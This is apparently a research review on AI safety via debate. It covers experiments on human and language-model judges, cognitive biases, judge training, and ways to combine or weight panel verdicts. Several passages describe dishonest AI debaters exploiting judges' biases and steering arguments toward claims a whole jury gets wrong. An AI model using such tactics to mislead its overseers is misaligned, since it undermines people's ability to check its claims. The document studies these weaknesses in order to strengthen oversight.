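Judges with no opinion on a question can still be swayed by how a debater presents a case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using facts from the same story. In most debates, the researchers slanted one side's later speeches with a style of argument meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They slanted the honest side as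 often as the dishonest one to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

Slanted presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side it favoured. The researchers kept only slanted debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical attempt might have less effect. But a debater trained to win might find more effective methods.

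Judges who reported more experience of judging or taking part in debates were no more accurate and no less likely to side with the slanted debater. Judges who were more familiar with detective stories seemed to do worse, as 42% of the most familiar chose the real culprit, compared with 58% of the least familiar. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

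Knowing about the particular weakness did not measurably help either. Each extra point of familiarity on a seven-point scale left the odds of siding with the slanted debater unchanged (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Given that interval, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top could have cut those odds by more than half or more than doubled them. The result gives no reason to rely on familiarity, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

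After the verdict, the researchers asked judges which side had seemed biased. In the slanted debates, 88 of 297 judges identified the slanted side. These judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Some of the 88 may have noticed the slant and resisted it, but others may have called the side biased because they had just rejected it. About half of the judges who saw a debate with no added slant also reported bias.

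The judges who identified the slanted side were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. Because the slanted side was honest in half the debates, judges who distrusted it lost about as many right answers as they gained. Warning judges about a style of argument would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used that style more often than honest ones.

Across all the debates, judges chose the real culprit only about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. Experience might matter more when a debate gives judges better evidence. Among judges who explained their decision, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This advantage depended on the story, so teaching judges to rely on physical evidence might not always help. In one story, judges who relied on it did far better than the others (85% against 25%), while in another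 they did somewhat worse (63% against 76%).

### Considering the opposite

Michael's, Rahman's, Carro's and Liu's teams did not compare trained judges with untrained ones. The trials that tested training were in other fields, and some measured bias but not accuracy.

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. The request to be fair made little difference. Students who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and their views did not move further apart. The students had just read the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep considering the opposite later.

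A debate already supplies opposing arguments, but it doesn't make judges ask whether they would accept the same reasoning from the other side. In the closest test from an oversight experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped on questions the model got wrong but did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Researchers could easily run a more direct test by giving the 1984 instruction to a random half of the judges, showing both halves the same debates, and counting how often judges in each half switch to the right or wrong answer.

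### Practice with feedback

Calibration training gives people repeated practice at stating probabilities and shows them how often they were right. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

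Training in forecasting has had smaller but longer-lasting effects. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Irving and Askell cite evidence that such training still helped one to two years later. A similar improvement would have lowered the Brier score in the COVID-19 debates from 0.231 to between 0.206 and 0.217. But forecasters must gather and weigh evidence themselves, so the same training might help debate judges less.

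Michael and colleagues gave their judges much of what calibration training involves. Judges learned the right answer after every debate and could see in advance how each possible outcome would affect their score. They competed on a leaderboard, and the team met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Even so, when judges of debates between people were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. The study had no group that judged without feedback, so we cannot tell how much the feedback helped.

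The scoring rule may have been too lenient to correct overconfidence. A judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time loses an average of about 0.055 points per debate compared with saying 88%, almost the same as the 0.05-point penalty for one extra round. Judges paid by the hour, whatever their score, had little reason to avoid such a small loss. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training for future judges.

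### Training against bias

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested single training sessions on several biases, including confirmation bias. People either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% at both points. These figures come from tests of the biases that the training covered.

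Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) provide better evidence of practical value in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after an apparently unrelated business exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained before the exercise were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis. The exercise didn't remind students of the training, and a debate judge would have no reminder in ordinary work either.

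The mistakes judges made in Michael and colleagues' experiment suggest what training for debate could cover. The published percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates between people. In about nine of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In about seven, the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's false intuition, which is how one would expect a mistaken prior to cause errors. In eight, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Some verdicts involved more than one of these mistakes.

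A rule could prevent early stopping without any training. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind. If the extra round had corrected all eight wrong verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some judges could also switch from right answers to wrong ones. Liu and colleagues propose that judges use a checklist to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They took the idea from research on courtroom judges. Neither the checklist nor the extra round has yet had a controlled trial with debate judges.

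### Testing judges when nobody knows the answer

Experimenters can compare judges' accuracy only on questions with known answers, but developers need judges for questions whose answers are unknown. Irving and Askell therefore want ways to pick good judges without knowing the right answers, such as comparing their verdicts with those of people given more time. Researchers would first have to test these methods on questions with known answers, to check that they work and don't introduce bias.

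*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes related questions that experiments could answer. One is whether giving people more time improves their judgments enough to make up for collecting fewer of them. Others are whether people ask an AI the most informative questions, and whether small changes in what judges see lead to very different results.

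Researchers can partly test this stability without knowing the right answer by showing a judge the same debate twice, with the order of the sides swapped. A judge who reverses the verdict must have been wrong once. However, a judge with a firm mistaken belief would pass by giving the same wrong answer both times. Choosing judges for consistency could therefore favour those whose priors are hardest to change.

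If judges can't be made reliable enough, the protocol could allow for some of their mistakes. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers on a small share of questions, such as 1%, using a rule he fixes in advance. In principle, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive errors in any such small set of answers. Nobody needs to know which of the judge's answers are wrong, as long as the errors are rare enough.

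It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the error rate. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer the argument towards those questions, especially where a false belief is widely shared. A commenter on the proposal also asks how anyone could measure the error rate without true answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply is that larger teams with more time and expertise could supply better answers in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance until it starts to prevent useful work and then lower it slightly, but the allowance would then depend on how much protection is practical rather than on the judges' actual error rate.

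## Combining and weighting judges who start from different beliefs

Developers who cannot find a reliable judge could ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts. This works well when the judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong. When most of the judges share a mistaken belief, the combined verdict is usually wrong too. Carro and colleagues compared several ways of combining judges and found that accuracy depended far more on the panel members' beliefs than on the rule for counting their votes.

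### What a majority vote can correct

Take three judges who are each right with probability *p* and who make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³. It is also right if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so this has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

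| Each judge alone | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 58% | 62% | 67% |
| 44% | 41% | 37% |

The first row uses the final accuracy of Carro's debate judges with true general beliefs, and the last row uses that of judges with false ones. Voting makes the judges with true beliefs more accurate and those with false beliefs less accurate, and a larger panel increases both effects.

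The formula is a simple case of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2023) explains that if people vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Judges of the same debate are rarely independent, because a misleading speech can mislead all of them. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of being right in three debates out of four, but only a 10% chance in the fourth. A single judge is then right 70% of the time. A majority of three judges is right only 74% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 75%.

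Judges in the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues shared a weakness. Of the 196 who explained their decisions, 121 (62%) sided with the debater whose speeches the researchers had slanted. A majority of three such judges would side with that debater about 67% of the time, whether or not the debater was honest.

In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might prevent this. If every judge is wrong about the same 100 claims out of 10,000, a debater can use any of those claims to mislead the whole jury. If three judges are each wrong about 100 claims, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about only three claims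 on average. Even then, a capable debater might find one of those claims and steer the argument towards it.

### Seventy-two panels that never met

After their experiments had ended, Carro and colleagues assembled 72 panels, each from the answers of three people who had read the same debate, so the members of a panel never met. They counted the votes equally, then weighted each vote by the judge's confidence after the debate. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

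| Belief held by most of the panel | Voting rule | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Equal | 24 of 36 (67%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| True | By confidence | 26 of 36 (72%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| False | Equal | 7 of 36 (19%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| False | By confidence | 7 of 36 (19%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| All panels | Equal | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| All panels | By confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

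Under both rules, panels improved by 19.4 points (p = .028), more than single judges did in any of the experiments. But most of the gain came from the debates. Among the 216 panel members, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points in individual accuracy. When judges are right about half the time, each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-person majority, so a 13-point gain for individuals becomes a 19.4-point gain for panels.

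Comparing the final accuracy of panels and individuals better measures what voting added. The panels came from three experiments in which 324 people judged a debate, and 190 of them (59%) were right afterwards. Panels with equal votes were right 62.5% of the time, so voting added about 4 percentage points, as the formula predicts.

Weighting votes by confidence produced two more correct verdicts than equal voting, both before and after the debates. That difference is too small to show which rule is better. It might also change if the researchers grouped the same people into different panels, which they could check by regrouping the existing answers many times.

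The gap between panels with true-belief and false-belief majorities was much larger. With confidence weighting, 31 of the 36 panels with a true-belief majority reached the right answer, compared with 16 of the 36 with a false-belief majority. If the majority's belief made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

The gap in accuracy between panels where most members held the true belief and panels where most held the false one is wider than individual accuracy would suggest. Members who held the true belief were right 70% of the time, and those who held the false belief were right 44% of the time. If every panel had been split two to one, equal voting at those rates would have been right in 67% of panels with a true majority and 54% of those with a false majority. It was actually right in 83% and 42%. The gap may be wider because some panels had three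 members with the same belief, and because the topics on which more people held the false belief were harder.

A developer who doesn't know which belief is true can't tell the two kinds of panel apart. Confidence helps little, since after the debate it averaged 69 among judges with the true belief and 66 among those with the false belief. The developer could form two panels with opposite majorities and accept a verdict only when they agree. If their errors were independent, panels as accurate as these would agree on 46% of questions, and 83% of the shared verdicts would be right. In practice the shared verdicts would probably be less accurate, because both panels would read the same debate.

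### Discussion among judges

The same team had 127 people discuss a debate after reading it. They met in online chat rooms of two to four, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. 80 of them had the right answer before the discussion, and 79 did afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two language models, one defending each answer. The number of people with the right answer rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be due to chance, and average confidence again rose by 5 points.

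Discussion worked much better in an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people, which Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) describe in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. People estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. People's second estimates were hardly better than their first on questions the groups did not discuss, so extra time to think does not explain the improvement.

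The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. People estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower can draw on different knowledge, such as having seen the tower or knowing the height of a storey, while Carro's judges had all read the same few hundred words on a subject they knew little about. Averaging also lets guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low, which cannot happen when there are only two answers. Finally, Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several separate groups, whereas Carro's team measured the accuracy of individuals after a single discussion. Nobody has yet had several groups discuss the same AI debate separately and then taken a vote among the groups.

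Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* that people's factual beliefs became more accurate and less polarised even when they exchanged information only with members of their own party. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports Becker's caution that the participants were motivated to be accurate. People who care more about defending their side might not improve.

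Baccini and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from computer simulations. Their simulated people started with varying beliefs about a two-choice question, but on average gave the right answer more than a 50% chance. They took turns giving arguments for the side they favoured, and everyone else updated by Bayes' rule. The majority was right in 84% of groups before discussion, but after discussion without bias it was right in 65% of groups of 11 people and 52% of groups of 501. A few early speakers on the wrong side could win over people with weak opinions.

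The researchers then gave the simulated people a confirmation bias. In small groups, this meant the majority was right somewhat more often after discussion, but only because fewer people changed their minds. Arguments for the false answer were as strong in the simulation as arguments for the truth, so discussion could add no information about which answer was right and could only disturb starting beliefs that already favoured the truth. Discussion should do better if arguments for the truth are usually stronger, as supporters of debate hope.

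Studies may disagree partly because their groups start with different estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether social influence helped depended on the combination of how first estimates were distributed and how much a few members dominated the group. A discussion rule that works on one set of questions may therefore fail on another.

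Mixing people with opposing views may also improve a group's work. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically mixed teams of editors produced better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. However, the editors chose what to work on and could spend months finding sources and arguing over the wording.

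Strangers on a panel might listen mainly to people like themselves. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people turned to others who shared their politics for help with an unrelated task, even when people with different politics were more accurate at it. Having panel members vote separately avoids this problem. Hiding their politics could reduce it, although they would soon reveal some of their politics when discussing vaccines or climate change.

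### Panels of language models

Because the judges were language models, Carro and colleagues could control how many panel members held each belief. They gave each judge on a panel of three or seven a true or false general belief, so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. In most of these panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.

In three-judge panels that discussed the debate without having to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answer. When consensus was not required, minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer only 18% of the time.

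The consensus rule lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Almost all of the loss came from panels with a true-belief majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. But the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4% of the total, or about 16 panels. The number of correct verdicts fell by 19 overall, so failures to agree could account for most of the loss.

The researchers also made panels more diverse by mixing five models and giving each judge a persona with details such as religion and politics. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in diverse panels of seven (p = .006), while accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven Claude judges. In diverse panels of three, accuracy rose by 4 points, but the increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

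It is not clear that diversity itself caused the improvement. The diverse judges followed their assigned beliefs less closely, so more of them answered correctly before the debate. In panels of seven where four judges were assigned a false belief, 43% of these initial answers would have been right if every judge had kept to its role. The actual figure was 57% in diverse panels and 45% in Claude panels. A discussion is more likely to reach the truth when more participants start with the right answer. The experiment also changed the models and the personas together, so it cannot separate their effects.

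Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any protocol. When the judges were copies of one model and most of them shared a false belief, extra judges mostly repeated the same mistake, as Voudouris and co-authors had predicted. They also described a more worrying case, in which a debater looks for claims that a whole jury gets wrong. That case remains untested because Carro's debaters had to defend fixed statements.

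### Choosing how much each vote should count

Equal voting needs no information about the judges, but it counts an expert's verdict the same as a guess. Weighting votes by confidence lets judges indicate how much they know. In Carro's human panels, one judge could outvote two others only if their confidence rating was higher than the other two combined, such as 90 against 40 and 45. The average rating was 68, so this must have been uncommon, which would explain why the two rules gave such similar results.

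For the panels of seven Claude judges, the researchers used a version of the rule that gave confidence more influence, so confident minorities outweighed the majority more often. Compared with equal voting, this version raised accuracy after the debate from 21% to 43% in panels where most judges started with a false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 81% in panels where most started with a true belief.

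A judge's track record provides a better weight, if it is accurate. When a judge who is right with probability *p* votes for an answer, the vote is evidence for that answer with a likelihood ratio of *p* / (1 − *p*). The ratios of independent judges multiply, so their logarithms add, and the best weight for each vote is

weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A judge who is right 90% of the time provides evidence of 9 to 1. Two judges who are right 75% of the time provide 3 to 1 each, or 9 to 1 together, so they exactly balance the better judge. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so their vote counts in favour of the other answer.

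Weighting judges by track record would rarely matter for judges like those of Michael and colleagues, whose estimated accuracy in debates between people ran from 79% for a weaker judge to 90% for a stronger one. The stronger judge's verdict provides evidence of 9 to 1. Two weaker judges who both disagree with that verdict provide about 3.8 to 1 each, or 14 to 1 together, so they outweigh the stronger judge. Among three judges in this range, weighting would therefore give the same verdict as an equal vote. Weighting could matter more when judges question a consultant, since their accuracy varied far more in those sessions.

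Short records are also a problem because a judge who has not yet made a mistake would get an infinite weight. Developers would have to use a more cautious estimate of that judge's accuracy.

Rating judges by how often they agree with what already seems true may be risky, though developers might do it when nobody knows the right answers. In simulations reported in *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), a common strategy for gauging the accuracy of sources polarised people even when they cared only about accuracy, and more so in larger networks.

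Researchers could also weight judges by the reasons they give for their verdicts. Of the eight judges in Liu's experiment who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debate, only two sided with the slanted debater, compared with 63% of the others. Eight judges are too few to justify a weighting rule, but researchers could ask every judge for a reason and test whether verdicts based on inconsistencies are more often right.

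### Weighting judges by how far they moved

All of these rules use the judges' final answers, which depend partly on their prior beliefs. Another approach is to measure how much the debate changed each judge's belief, regardless of where that belief started. In the following example, three judges begin with a strong belief in answer A and finish less sure of it.

| Judge | Belief in A before | Belief in A after | Odds on A before | Odds on A after | Shift against A | Logarithm of the shift |
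|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 65% | 9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 4.8 times | 1.58 |
| Second | 80% | 60% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.7 times | 0.98 |
| Third | 80% | 55% | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 3.3 times | 1.19 |

All three judges still think A is more likely, so A wins whether their votes count equally or have any other positive weights. But every judge moved towards B. The logarithms average 1.25, which means the odds shifted towards B by a factor of about 3.5. A judge who started at even odds and moved that far would finish at 3.5 to 1 in favour of B, or 78%.

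Averaging makes sense here because the judges all responded to the same debate. Multiplying their shifts would give 42 to 1, or 98%, but would count the same arguments three times. The median is safer than the average if one judge might give an extreme answer. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show that when a panel of language models scores outputs, a single faulty judge can bias the usual combined score without limit. In this example, the median shift gives B 77%, almost the same as the average shift does.

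Starting from even odds ignores what the judges knew beforehand. This helps if their shared belief is a common mistake, but hurts if they had good reasons for it. A compromise is to start from how often first answers on the topic are right. That rate was roughly 62% in the COVID-19 experiment, which would make the starting odds 1.6 to 1 in favour of A, and the same shift would leave B at 68%.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if they have learned nothing. If a judge drifts from 90% to 80% confidence in A this way, the odds on B rise by a factor of 2.25, which is enough to move B from 50% to 69%. Researchers could measure this drift in a control group that reads no debate, and subtract it. That would not correct for confirmation bias, since a judge who dismisses good arguments for B will still move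 too little.

A more basic objection is that the rule favours the more persuasive side, whether or not it is right. If A is true in the example, all three judges resisted a misleading case, and an equal vote would have given the right verdict, but counting only their change of belief gives the wrong one. A single consultant usually moves judges towards the answer it defends, so the rule would mostly return whichever answer the consultant was randomly assigned.

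In a debate, the opponent's arguments should cancel some of this persuasion, but the result can depend on who speaks last. When Kenton and colleagues trained models with a weakened AI judge, the critic easily swayed the judge. Giving the first debater a reply raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge had reached without that reply. Developers who rewarded debaters for changing judges' beliefs would need to give both sides an equal chance to do so.

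When developers train debaters by rewarding them for the final verdict, a debater defending a popular falsehood can win with weak arguments. Rewarding the change in judges' beliefs would remove this head start, and the debater defending the unpopular truth would earn some reward for lowering judges' confidence in the falsehood from 90% to 65%.

Parts of this idea have precedents. In the American debate series Intelligence Squared, the audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more support won. In Baccini's simulations, people exchanged likelihood ratios instead of their overall beliefs, which also separates the evidence from the speaker's prior. Navajas and colleagues tested nearly the opposite rule, giving more weight to people who resisted changing their estimates. That rule and six other simple rules, including weighting by confidence, produced less accurate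 answers than those that groups agreed on through discussion.

No debate experiment appears to have tested weighting judges by their change of belief, but existing results suggest when it might help. In Carro's panels, 43 of the 58 members who switched answers (74%) moved to the right one, while the panels' confidence-weighted verdicts were right 65% of the time. In the COVID-19 debates, judges' confidence moved towards the truth only about 59% of the time, while their final answers were right 70% of the time. Those judges had started with more right answers, so ignoring their first beliefs would have discarded useful information.

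Carro and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could apply the rule to the same 72 panels. They would first have to convert the confidence ratings into probabilities, for example by treating 0 as 50% and 100 as nearly certain. The main question would be whether the rule corrects more of the 20 wrong verdicts from panels with a false-belief majority than it overturns of the 31 right verdicts from panels with a true-belief majority.
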